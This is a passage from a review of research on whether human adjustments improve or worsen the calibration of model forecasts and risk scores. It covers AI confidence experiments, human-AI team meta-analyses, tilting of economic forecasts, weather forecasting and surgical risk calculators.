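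People who simply saw the model's estimate did slightly worse than the last row in both tasks. By Murphy's formula, their calibration error must therefore have been larger than their resolution. In the pretrial task, it must have been at least 0.007, a typical gap of eight percentage points or more between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Green and Chen had found the pretrial model itself well calibrated.

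One group, which the table leaves out, did edit the model's estimates. Their answer form was prefilled with the model's probability, which they could keep or change. In the pretrial task, they scored significantly worse than the model and about the same as people who saw the estimate beside an empty form. This is direct evidence that edits made the model's probabilities worse, although Green and Chen did not separate the loss into calibration and resolution.

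Learning each outcome made people's estimates worse. On the first pretrial case, 43% of the people in this group matched the model, but on later cases only 26% did. They also gave extreme answers far more often. After the first case, answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common in the pretrial task and 2.8 times as common in the loan task. Many people seem to have responded to these yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a defendant violated release, by trying to guess the outcome instead of estimating its probability.

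People who gave their own estimate first did better, partly because they learned something from the model. In the pretrial task, even the estimates they made before seeing the model's figure for a case scored 0.228, compared with 0.250 for people who never saw the model.

Participants could not tell how reliable they or the model were. In the first experiment, more confident people had worse scores. In the second, in every group that saw the model, people who did better were no more confident in their own answers, and people for whom the model did better did not rate it as more accurate. Everyone used the same model, and its score differed between participants only because they saw different cases. Participants who did not learn the outcomes could not have known whether the model had done well on their 40 cases, but those who did learn them could not tell either.

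Both models were ordinary statistical tools of their time. The pretrial model used five facts about each defendant and had an AUROC of about 0.66, so it ranked cases only moderately well. People might defer more to a stronger model, but unjustified changes to its estimates would also do more harm.

### Learning how much to trust a stated confidence

A user who has seen many of an AI's answers might learn how far to discount its confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI thought had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned whether it was. Every colour always had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

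The AI was right half the time in every group, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed.

| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
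| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the participants' learning with a formula like the one for the calibration slope:

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is the user's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the user responds to its confidence. After each round, the model calculates an error, which is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the accuracy the user expected. It then changes b by a learning rate times the error, and w by another learning rate times the error times the log-odds of the stated confidence. The learning rates can differ between right and wrong answers.

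At the start, b averaged about 0.6 and w about 0.7, so people treated a stated 50% as about 65%. Suppose an overconfident AI then says 90% and is wrong. The user had treated that 90% as about 89%, so the error is −0.89. With that group's average learning rates after a wrong answer, b falls to about 0.19 and w to about 0.60. The user will then treat the AI's next 90% as about 82%.

Over the 50 rounds, average baseline trust fell to −1.9 in the overconfident group and rose to 2.5 in the underconfident group, so people learned to correct both kinds of error. The reversed AI was much harder to correct for, because people had to learn that higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right. In that group, 44% of people got no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, their average w was almost zero, so they had learned to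 ignore the AI's confidence but not to reverse it.

Most AI systems would be harder to learn from than the ones in this experiment. Li and Steyvers's method of generating the confidence figures implies that the overconfident AI was right about 95% of the time when it said 80%, but only about a quarter of the time when it said 70%. Participants could do very well by finding a cut-off between the two. An AI that is right 75% of the time when it says 90% gives no such clear signal, and a user may need dozens of cases to notice the overconfidence. Participants only judged whether answers were correct, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have replaced the AI's percentages with accurate ones.

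### Miscalibration that users do not notice

Without feedback, users may not notice that an AI is miscalibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photo from three options. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

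| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI, and 26% of those with the overconfident one, recognised that its confidence was miscalibrated. Most thought it was about right, so they followed the underconfident AI's advice too rarely and the overconfident AI's advice too often.

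In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on each answer during a practice phase. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. They followed fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong suggestions but also rejected more of its correct ones, and their overall results did not improve significantly. The information should have changed how they read the AI's confidence, but it also lowered their trust in its answers, even though the AI was as accurate as before.

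These participants chose cities rather than editing probabilities, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests a problem with only warning users that a model is overconfident. Users learn which way to correct but not by how much, and if they correct by more than twice the right amount, the estimate ends up further off than if they had left it alone.

### Users' own confidence drifts toward the AI's

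Working with an AI can change the user's own confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to use facts such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again, giving their confidence each time. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, with an average confidence of 80.4%. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

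In the middle stage, participants answered each question before they saw the AI's response, so that response could not have influenced them. Their average confidence still moved closer to the AI's 80.4%, and it stayed closer in the last stage, when they worked without the AI. The shift was similar whether the AI advised participants, shared the decision with them or made it alone. It was weaker among people who learned after each question whether they had been right, and by the last stage their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

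The drift worsens calibration for people who are overconfident but less confident than the AI, because it raises their confidence without making them more accurate. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were in this position. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving toward its level helped them. The remaining 44 were underconfident. A small move helped them, but a large one could make them overconfident.

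Li and colleagues also report that, among the 201 people, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had larger calibration errors. This is mostly arithmetic, because among equally accurate people who are all overconfident, the more confident ones must have larger errors. The experiment also had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may explain part of the change. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident, but this link disappeared in the later stages, which is stronger evidence of harm.

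When the AI acted as an adviser, people's confidence in their final answers was even closer to the AI's confidence. The average gap was 3 percentage points, compared with 8 for their first answers. This may be reasonable, because 88% of the final answers agreed with the AI's, and the AI was right 80% of the time. It becomes a problem when users carry that confidence over to answers they reach without help.

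The drift also makes it harder to combine a person's estimate with a machine's. Suppose a planner has spent months using a forecasting model that usually reports high confidence, and the planner's own estimates have become more confident too. If the planner and the model agree about a new product, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the planner's confidence came from the model.

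### A cautious AI that improved people's calibration

If people's confidence moves toward an AI's, an AI that is less confident than they are might make them better calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* found this effect in the blood-cell experiment described earlier. The 300 novices first judged 100 cells and learned the correct answer after each one. They then judged 100 more, seeing the AI's output after each judgment instead of the answer. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback.

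In the second phase, one group saw the classifier's original, overcautious probabilities, another saw the recalibrated ones, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. In the group that saw them, the reliability term of the Brier score fell from about 0.063 in the first phase to 0.041 in the last, while it hardly changed in the other two groups. That group's average calibration slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55. If these people were otherwise no better at telling the cells apart, a cell they would once have rated 90% likely to be a blast would now get about 76%, which is much closer to the true frequency of about 65% but still too high.

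People had learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells deserved less certainty. Their accuracy and resolution improved no more than those of the other groups. The researchers also corrected each person's probabilities for being too extreme or not extreme enough overall. The corrected probabilities of people who saw the AI's percentages did not become more informative than those of people who saw only labels, as would be expected if they had learned which cells were hard.

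This experiment measured what the novices learned rather than how they edited the classifier's probabilities, because they made their final judgments after the classifier was removed. If they had edited the probabilities, their tendency toward extreme answers might have improved the calibration of the cautious version and worsened that of the recalibrated one. The experiment also took place in a single session, so the improvement may not last.

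### Correcting the concepts behind a prediction

Some models let people edit an intermediate estimate instead of the final probability. A concept-based model first estimates the probability of features that people can recognise, such as a curved beak or a blue wing, and then uses these estimates to predict an answer, such as the bird's species. If a person thinks the estimate for the beak is wrong, they can replace it, and the model recalculates its prediction.

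Developers often test concept-based AI models as if the person using them were always certain and correct. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people are unsure. In the study, 89 people described bird photos using 28 groups of concepts, such as beak shape and wing colour. They chose the options they thought plausible and dragged bars to show how probable each one was.

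On average, people gave probabilities that were too low for unlikely features and too high for likely ones. Their most common answers were 0 and 100%. Collins and colleagues suggest that people saved effort by considering only a few options and by rounding high probabilities up to certainty. However, the researchers judged the answers against typical features of each species, not against a perfect description of each photo. If a bird's tail is hidden, it is sensible to give several tail shapes some probability, but this method can count that as an error.

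The researchers then put these human probabilities into models in place of the models' own estimates. Some replacements changed a wrong species to the right one, and others did the reverse. About half of the photos were ones the models usually got wrong, which left more room for improvement than ordinary use would.

An extreme answer can badly distort the result at this stage. Suppose a beak is 80% likely to be dagger-shaped and 20% likely to be hooked, but a person enters 100% and 0%. If the final step followed the rules of probability exactly, it would rule out every species with a hooked beak, however well the other features matched. A neural network doesn't apply those rules exactly, but a 0% entry may still outweigh evidence that should have counted.

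Cautious answers can also cause problems, particularly if the model was trained on concepts that were always marked as present or absent. In simulations with chest X-rays and handwritten digits, Collins and colleagues found that even slight uncertainty in the corrections made them much less useful. Training the models on uncertain concepts helped, unless the training data were too uncertain.

Confidence stated in words created another problem, because the researchers had to convert it to numbers. In an older set of bird labels, people had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the number the researchers chose for "probably" sometimes changed the model's accuracy greatly. A hospital or company that lets people correct a model in words would also have to choose numbers for those words.

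Participants never saw the models' own estimates for the concepts, so the experiment tested how people replace estimates rather than how they adjust them. It measured whether the final species was right, not whether the final probabilities were calibrated. An overly extreme correction could move a prediction in the right direction but still give it far too high a probability.

### What studies of human-AI teams measure

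There is far more evidence on how well people and AI perform together than on edited probabilities. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI team with people alone and with whichever did better alone, people or the AI. To put different tasks on one scale, it used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

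Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by an average of 0.23. Teams beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when it outperformed people. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the cases.

Two tasks from the same experiment illustrate this. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people working with the AI were right 69% of the time. In identifying birds, those figures were 81% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results across the experiments.

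The average has not improved in more recent research. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor that updates as new studies appear, estimates that people working with AI outperform people alone by 0.53 but fall short of the better of the two, the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The shortfall estimate is based on 171 results, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so there is no clear sign that the shortfall has grown.

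In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that most experiments gave people little chance to learn how to work with the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. Teams in these conditions did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.12, while teams in other conditions did worse, by 0.17. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The advantage of feedback appeared mainly when the AI also explained its answers.

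None of those experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result. Green and Chen's experiment, which was too early to be included in the analysis, did assign it at random, and feedback made people's probabilities worse. Both findings may be right, because being told "correct" or "wrong" can help someone choose between two answers but can also lead them to give probabilities of 0 or 100%.

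Comparing the team with the better of the two also makes the average team look a little worse than it is. If people and the AI are about equally good, one of them will score higher by luck, and the team has to match that lucky score.

More importantly for edits, these analyses measure accuracy, error or quality, but seldom measure whether the final probabilities match how often events happen. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions, says it is 70% sure of each answer, and gets 90 right. A person overrules some of the answers, says they are 85% sure of each final one, and gets 85 right. Accuracy has fallen by five points, but the probabilities have gone from much too cautious to perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score has improved slightly, from 0.130 to 0.128. Edits can also worsen calibration without changing any yes-or-no prediction, as Planner A's did in the earlier sell-out example.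 If a study measured only accuracy, this person's changes would appear harmful and the harm done by Planner A would go undetected.

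## Records of real forecasts that professionals adjusted

Economists, weather forecasters and demand planners adjust forecasts as part of their jobs. They know more about their subjects than most participants in experiments do, and some have decades of forecasts that researchers can score. Their adjustments often improve the centre of a model's forecast, especially when circumstances are changing, but they improve the width of its uncertainty range much less often and sometimes make it worse.

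### The mean, variance and skew of UK forecasts

Economic forecasts are useful for studying changes to a whole distribution, because professional forecasters regularly publish one. For example, the Bank of England's rate-setting committee judges whether inflation is more uncertain than in the past and whether the risks are skewed (larger on one side).

Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021), in *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?*, compared professional forecasters' distributions for UK output growth and inflation with distributions from statistical models. To test each kind of judgment separately, they then replaced the mean, variance or skew of the models' forecasts with the professionals' and checked whether the scores improved.

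Overall, the statistical models were hard to improve on. The professionals' judgments about the mean tended to help at short horizons and when the economy was unusually uncertain. Their judgments about the variance made short-horizon forecasts worse, but could improve estimates of extreme outcomes further ahead. Their judgments about skew generally made forecasts worse. The one exception was longer-horizon forecasts of output growth after the Great Recession of 2007–2009, when the models were slow to reflect the reduced risk of a slump.

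"Judgment" in this study means the gap between the professionals' distribution and the model's. The professionals gave their own distributions, and nobody observed them editing a model's output. Many probably used models of their own, so the gap also reflects differences in data and method. The evidence about edits is therefore indirect, but it is close to the practical question of what would have happened if an institution had replaced one feature of its model's forecast with the professionals' version.

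### How entropic tilting works

Galvão and colleagues used a four-step method called entropic tilting, which changes one feature of a distribution while altering the rest as little as possible.

1. Simulate thousands of possible futures from the model and give each the same weight.
2. Choose the feature to match, such as the professionals' mean.
3. Find new weights that produce this feature and otherwise stay as close as possible to the old ones.
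4. Recalculate the forecast's probabilities and ranges with the new weights.

In a simple example from Clark and Mertens (2025), *Entropic Tilting of Forecasts to SPF Histograms*, a model gives a 60% probability of inflation above 2% next year, and professionals give 50%. Tilting multiplies the weight of every simulated future with inflation above 2% by 5/6 and the weight of every other future by 5/4, so that each group totals 50%. The relative weights within each group don't change, so a future with 5% inflation is as likely relative to one with 3% as it was in the original model.

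In step 3, "close" has an exact meaning. If π is a future's old weight and π* its new one, the method minimises the relative entropy:

Σ π* log(π*/π)

This sum is zero if no weight changes and grows as the new distribution moves away from the old one. If the target is a new mean, the solution multiplies the weight of each future y by exp(γy) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A computer finds the γ that gives the target mean.

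Tilting a bell curve to a new mean moves its centre and leaves its width unchanged. In the earlier example, the planner's model gave a 90% range of 800 to 1,200 units, and customers' plans implied 73 extra units. Tilting to the new mean makes demand of 1,200 about 2.7 times as likely as before, relative to demand of 1,000. The range becomes 873 to 1,273. If the planner also supplies a standard deviation 20% smaller than the model's, tilting to both the mean and the standard deviation gives 913 to 1,233, the correct range in that example. Comparing the scores of the two tilted forecasts shows whether the planner's judgment of the width improved the forecast.

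Tilting can only reweight futures that the model has simulated. If the professionals expect something to which the model gives almost no probability, a handful of futures get most of the weight, and the resulting distribution can have an odd shape with two peaks.

### Good centres and narrow ranges in the euro area

In *Combining Bayesian VAR and survey density forecasts*, Bańbura, Brenna and colleagues used the same method on forecasts of euro-area growth and inflation from 2001 to 2019. They combined 13 statistical models, giving more weight to those that had forecast well. Most were Bayesian vector autoregressions, which predict several economic series from their own and each other's past values. The judgments were the average answers to the European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which forecasters give a central forecast and the probability that the outcome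 will fall in each of several preset ranges.

The survey's central forecasts were more accurate than the combined models' in every case except growth two years ahead, but its distributions were consistently too narrow. The table shows the effect of tilting the combined forecast to match the survey's mean alone, and then both its mean and standard deviation. Scores are continuous ranked probability scores, where a negative change is an improvement. The calibration test checks whether outcomes fall evenly across the predicted distribution, and a p-value below 0.10 signals miscalibration.

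| Forecast | Models alone: calibration p-value | Survey mean: change in score | Survey mean: calibration p-value | Mean and standard deviation: change in score | Mean and standard deviation: calibration p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1 year ahead | 0.04 | −7% | 0.28 | −3% | below 0.001 |
| Growth, 2 years ahead | 0.02 | +3% | 0.004 | +10% | below 0.001 |
| Inflation, 1 year ahead | 0.84 | −6% | 0.16 | −6% | below 0.001 |
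| Inflation, 2 years ahead | 0.55 | −6% | 0.23 | −4% | below 0.001 |

Using the professionals' mean improved three of the four forecasts and removed the sign of miscalibration from the models' one-year growth forecasts. Adding the professionals' standard deviation as well gave a worse score than the mean alone in all four cases, although the difference was less than 1% for inflation one year ahead. It also made every forecast fail the calibration test, including the inflation forecasts, which had passed without human judgment.

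In three of the four cases, a forecast with both the professionals' better centre and their narrow range still scored better than the models alone, because the gain from the centre outweighed the loss from the range. An institution that checked only this score would have adopted the professionals' whole distribution. Its forecast would have been better overall but badly calibrated, much like Planner B's in the earlier sell-out example.

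The logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes forecasts that gave the actual outcome almost no probability, fell in all four cases when Bańbura and colleagues added the professionals' standard deviation. For growth two years ahead, it was 1.3 below the models' own score, equivalent to giving each outcome about 27% as much probability density as the models did. A few very bad misses may explain most of this drop. The researchers capped the penalty for any one quarter at −20, and about five quarters at that limit, out of 69, would be enough.

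The survey form probably caused some of those misses. In early 2009, the lowest bin for growth covered everything below −1.1%. Forecasters put a large probability in it, but couldn't show how much of that probability was for a deep slump. Growth in the target quarter was close to −5%. The survey's organisers later added ten bins, reaching down to −6.5%. Software that lets people edit a distribution could cause the same problem if its slider doesn't reach the outcomes that matter most.

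The form does not fully explain the overprecision, since the ranges for inflation were also too narrow. Averaging also tends to hide overprecision, because an average of many people's distributions includes their disagreement and is usually wider than a typical individual's. If the average is too narrow, most of the individual distributions are probably even narrower.

The advice about width reversed during the pandemic. Once the models included data from the collapse and rebound of 2020, their predicted distributions for growth in mid-2021 stretched from about −40% to +40%. Tilting each model to both the mean and the standard deviation of the professionals' survey narrowed these distributions to a useful range and improved the forecasts. The professionals' overprecision happened to offset a much larger error in the other direction. Bańbura and colleagues note that they had not modified the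 models to cope with extreme data, as other researchers have done, so a better model might have needed less adjustment.

Professionals can also correct a model that has gone out of date. Ganics and Odendahl (2021) found that a standard euro-area model predicted too much growth after the financial crisis, and that tilting its forecasts toward professionals' survey forecasts reduced the error. The model had been estimated on decades of faster growth, and the professionals could see that the economy had changed before years of new data came in.

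### What US forecasters add to a model

Clark and Mertens found larger benefits in the United States. They tilted a model's forecasts to match all the bin probabilities in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers growth, unemployment and core inflation (inflation without food and energy prices). The model already allowed for changing volatility and occasional extreme shocks. The table shows the change in the continuous ranked probability score from 1996 to 2025.

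| Horizon | Output growth | Unemployment | Core inflation | Short-term interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | −21% | −37% | −5% | −4% |
| 4 quarters ahead | −7% | −17% | −7% | −9% |
| 8 quarters ahead | −1% | −9% | −10% | −10% |
| 12 quarters ahead | 0% | −1% | −7% | −9% |

The survey has no bins for the interest rate. Interest rate forecasts improved anyway because tilting gives more weight to simulated futures with, say, high unemployment, and interest rates also tend to be low in those futures. An edit to one part of a joint forecast can therefore improve or damage parts that the editor never looked at.

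Some of the large gains for the current quarter probably come from newer data rather than expert judgment. The model used data up to the previous quarter, while the professionals answered in the middle of the current one and could already see some monthly figures. These figures are private information in the sense used earlier, but a model given them could use them too. The unemployment gains are the largest in the table but are not statistically significant, because a few dramatic quarters account for most of them.

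Nearly all the benefit of the professionals' help came from the years around the Great Recession and the start of the pandemic. In early 2009 the professionals put an 89% probability on output falling that year, while the model's forecast was much more optimistic. Between about 2014 and the pandemic, the model mostly did as well or better without their help. In calm periods the professionals seem to have known little that the model had not already learned from the data.

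The relative entropy between the two forecasts, which measures how much they differ, might help people decide when to accept a professional's changes, since anyone can calculate it before the outcome is known. Clark and Mertens found that it was small and stable until 2006 and rose around both crises, when tilting helped. Large disagreements may therefore deserve more attention than small ones. But this evidence comes from only two episodes, and a large disagreement could also mean that the professionals have panicked.

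These gains combine the effects of the professionals' views on the centre, width and shape. To separate them, Clark and Mertens repeated the exercise with only the median from each set of bins. The gains were smaller and less consistent, and some forecasts became less accurate. Matching the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles restored most of the gains, which suggests that the professionals' estimates of width had some value. But the median test is crude, because the researchers placed the median at the midpoint of whichever bin contained it. If a bin runs from 2% to 3%, the median becomes 2.5% even if the forecasters' answers imply 2.1%.

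An earlier US study, *What Is the Predictive Value of SPF Point and Density Forecasts?* (Clark, Ganics and Mertens, 2022), gives a less favourable picture of the professionals' widths. It started from a model centred on the survey's single-number forecasts. The model set the width of its ranges from the size of the survey's past errors, giving more weight to recent volatility. Because the model already included the professionals' central judgments, tilting it to their bin probabilities tested what the rest of their distributions added.

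The bin probabilities added very little. Between 1992 and 2022, tilting changed the score for output growth by 1% or less at every horizon and made inflation forecasts about 3% to 5% worse. It improved growth forecasts by about 5% between 2009 and 2016, probably again because it shifted the centre of the forecasts. In those years the bin probabilities implied lower growth than the survey's single-number forecasts did, and the recovery turned out to be slow.

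The probabilities the professionals assigned to inflation bins also disagreed with their single-number forecasts. They often implied higher inflation than those forecasts did, at a time when inflation kept coming in lower than expected. Clark and colleagues cite earlier evidence that forecasters update their probabilities more slowly than their central forecasts when news arrives. Someone who edits a model's forecast might likewise change the central figure promptly but leave the old range around it.

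A second version of the model is a cleaner test of width because it assumed that growth was always equally volatile, so its ranges did not widen in turbulent times or narrow in calm ones. Before the pandemic, it scored 5% to 7% worse than the main model at most horizons beyond a year and a half. Tilting it to the professionals' probabilities should have closed much of this gap if they had a good sense of when the economy was becoming harder to predict, but the tilted version was still 4% to 6% worse. A formula fitted to past forecast errors tracked changes in uncertainty better than the forecasters' stated probabilities did.

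### Professionals who state too much uncertainty

The laboratory experiments described earlier mostly find ranges that are too narrow, but US economic forecasters often give ranges that are too wide. Clements and Galvão (2017), in *Model and Survey Estimates of the Term Structure of US Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, compared the uncertainty forecasters stated about growth and inflation with their actual errors for each year from 1983 to 2014.

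The survey asks about each calendar year eight times, starting in the first quarter of the year before and ending in the last quarter of the year itself. For each of the eight horizons, Clements and Galvão averaged the standard deviations of the individual forecasters' distributions and compared this average with the typical size of the forecast errors. If the forecasters were well calibrated, the two should be about equal.

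For forecasts made during the target year, the stated uncertainty was too high for growth and inflation. For forecasts made more than a year ahead, it was too low for growth and about right for inflation.

Uncertainty about a calendar year should fall steeply as the year goes on. Annual growth compares the average level of output over four quarters with the average over the previous four, so it depends on seven quarterly growth rates. These have weights of ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½ and ¼. By the last quarter, six of the seven are known, at least provisionally, and the missing one has a weight of only ¼. If quarterly surprises are independent and equally large, the standard deviation at that point should be about 15% of what it was when all seven were unknown:

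0.25 / √(0.25² + 0.5² + 0.75² + 1² + 0.75² + 0.5² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.15

The forecasters reduced their stated uncertainty as the year went on, but not by enough. Clements and Galvão built a model that used the monthly and daily data available on each survey date. One quarter ahead, its central forecasts were about as accurate as the professionals', but its uncertainty estimates were about one-fourth as large as theirs for growth and about one-sixth as large for inflation. The model's ranges were, if anything, slightly too narrow at the shortest horizons.

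The result for growth depends on which figures the forecasters were trying to predict. Statistical agencies revise output figures for years, and Clements and Galvão judged the forecasts against an early release. The final figures differ more from the forecasts, and measured against them, the same growth distributions look slightly too narrow during the target year. The inflation distributions still look too wide.

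Both kinds of error could occur because forecasters' sense of uncertainty changes too little with the horizon. Their ranges would then be too narrow when most of the year is still unknown and too wide when most of it is known. The MBA students who forecast artificial series made a similar mistake by giving noisy and calm series ranges that were too alike. This explanation would also fit the euro-area results, in which ranges were too narrow at horizons of one and two years.

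An economist who adjusted a good model's forecasts to match this sense of width would narrow the long-range ones and widen the short-range ones. Both edits would worsen calibration, though their effects on average coverage could partly cancel out. Clark and colleagues left out the survey's probabilities for the current year because they did much worse than the model's.

Professionals' ranges could be too wide or too narrow on average and still be useful if their width varied sensibly with conditions. *Are macroeconomic density forecasts informative?* (Clements, 2018) tested this by comparing the US survey's distributions with a simple alternative that always assumed the average level of past uncertainty. The survey's combined distributions did not beat the alternative for growth or inflation, even at the shortest horizons, where the professionals knew most about current conditions and should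 have had their biggest advantage. Most individual forecasters did not beat it for inflation at those horizons either.

### Weather forecasters and fast feedback

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of professionals who give well-calibrated probabilities. Forecasters at the U.S. National Weather Service have long worked with statistical guidance, which converts the output of weather models into local forecasts, including a probability of rain. They see this guidance before issuing their own probability, so their work is much closer to editing than an economist's answer to a survey is.

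In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that the rain probabilities these forecasters issued closely matched the observed frequencies. In experiments, forecasters also gave temperature ranges that contained the actual temperature about as often as their stated probabilities implied. This is strong evidence that professionals can be well calibrated, but not that they improved the guidance. If the guidance was already calibrated, forecasters who stayed near it would have been calibrated too.

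In a 2005 study, Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass compared human forecasts of temperature and rain across the United States with guidance from weather models. A simple average of several models' guidance matched or beat the human forecasts at nearly all locations. The forecasters did best on the first day ahead and when temperatures were far from normal for the season. They seem to have had the same strengths as the economists, who helped most at short horizons and in unusual times. An average of several models is harder to beat than guidance from any one model, so forecasters could have improved on the guidance they had and still done worse than the average.

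Human judgment can also introduce a bias unrelated to knowledge of the weather. In 2008, Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim published a study of rain probabilities from The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster. The channel's near-term probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but when it gave a low probability, rain fell less often than stated. One plausible reason is that people complain more about unexpected rain than about an unexpectedly dry afternoon. A forecaster who raises 5% to 20% for this reason is advising people to prepare for rain, not estimating how likely it is. Bickel and Kim did not also score the original guidance, so their study cannot show how much of the bias came from human edits.

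Weather forecasters can learn from their mistakes far faster than economists. Suppose a forecaster says "30%" four times a week, but rain follows only 20% of the time. After six months, about 100 such forecasts will have produced 20 rainy days instead of 30, a gap of about two standard errors. Clements and Galvão's economists had one outcome a year for 32 years, so an economist whose ranges were too narrow could take decades to find out.

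Green and Chen's experiment showed that frequent feedback does not guarantee good calibration, but its participants judged only 40 cases. A weather forecaster sees thousands of outcomes and can check both their own probabilities and the guidance's against how often the events occurred. Murphy and Winkler's forecasters also had professional training and good guidance, so feedback may not be the main reason for their success.

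All these studies predate AI weather models. Better guidance leaves a forecaster fewer errors to correct, so adjustments that improved guidance in 2004 could make today's guidance worse.

### Demand planners and COVID-19 forecasters

Companies have large records of real edits because planning software often stores both the original forecast and the planner's adjusted one. But most of these forecasts are single numbers, so researchers can learn more from them about how edits affect the centre of a forecast than about how they affect its uncertainty.

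*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and two co-authors, 2009) analyzed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Planners' adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Planners probably made large changes when they knew about something specific, such as a promotion or a lost customer, and small ones when a figure just looked wrong to them. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism about sales.

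Companies now often measure "forecast value added", the gain or loss in accuracy from each step in the forecasting process. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and Shari De Baets applied this measure to about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. They found that adjustments improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products, and they found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked.

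An edit to the central forecast can still lower coverage if the software moves the model's range with it, as in the earlier example. If planners are habitually optimistic, the misses will mostly fall below the range, whose lower end a company uses to judge how much unsold stock it could be left with.

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Nikos Bosse and colleagues asked researchers and volunteers for full probability distributions of COVID-19 cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Participants set the centre and width of each distribution in a web app. The study is indirect evidence about edits to epidemiological models' forecasts, because participants did not start from the model forecasts with which it compared theirs.

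The participants' combined forecasts of cases two weeks ahead scored about 11% better than the other models' combined forecasts, although the participants were overconfident. Their forecasts of deaths two weeks ahead scored about 26% worse. Deaths follow cases after a delay, so a model can predict them fairly well from recent case numbers. Cases depend more on new restrictions and changes in behaviour, which people could read about in the news before they affected the data.

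## Records of professionals overriding risk scores

Hospitals and probation services often let staff change a computed risk score that seems wrong for a particular person. Probation officers who do this have mostly made reoffending scores worse at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones. Child-welfare screeners, by contrast, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. These records are harder to interpret than forecasts of rain or inflation because an override can change how a person is treated, and therefore the outcome.

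### How surgeons adjust a calculated risk

The American College of Surgeons runs an online calculator that estimates a patient's risk of death and other complications in the 30 days after an operation. *Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Bilimoria, Liu and colleagues, 2013) describes the first version to cover nearly all operations, which was built from the records of about 1.4 million patients. That version used 21 facts known before surgery, such as the patient's age and the type of operation, and ranked patients very well by risk of death, with an AUROC of 0.944.

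A surgeon may know about a serious problem that is not among those facts, so the calculator includes a Surgeon Adjustment Score with three levels. Level 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. Level 2 raises it to one standard deviation above the average predicted risk for that operation, and level 3 raises it to two standard deviations above. If the patient's estimate is already above the value for the chosen level, it doesn't change, so surgeons cannot lower an estimate.

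The table shows the levels for a hemicolectomy, an operation to remove part of the colon. The last column gives the change in odds when a surgeon moves an average patient from level 1 to level 2.

| Outcome | Level 1 (average patient) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.2% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 8.7 |
| Heart complication | 1.1% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 3.8 |
| Any complication | 22.1% | 34.3% | 46.5% | 1.8 |
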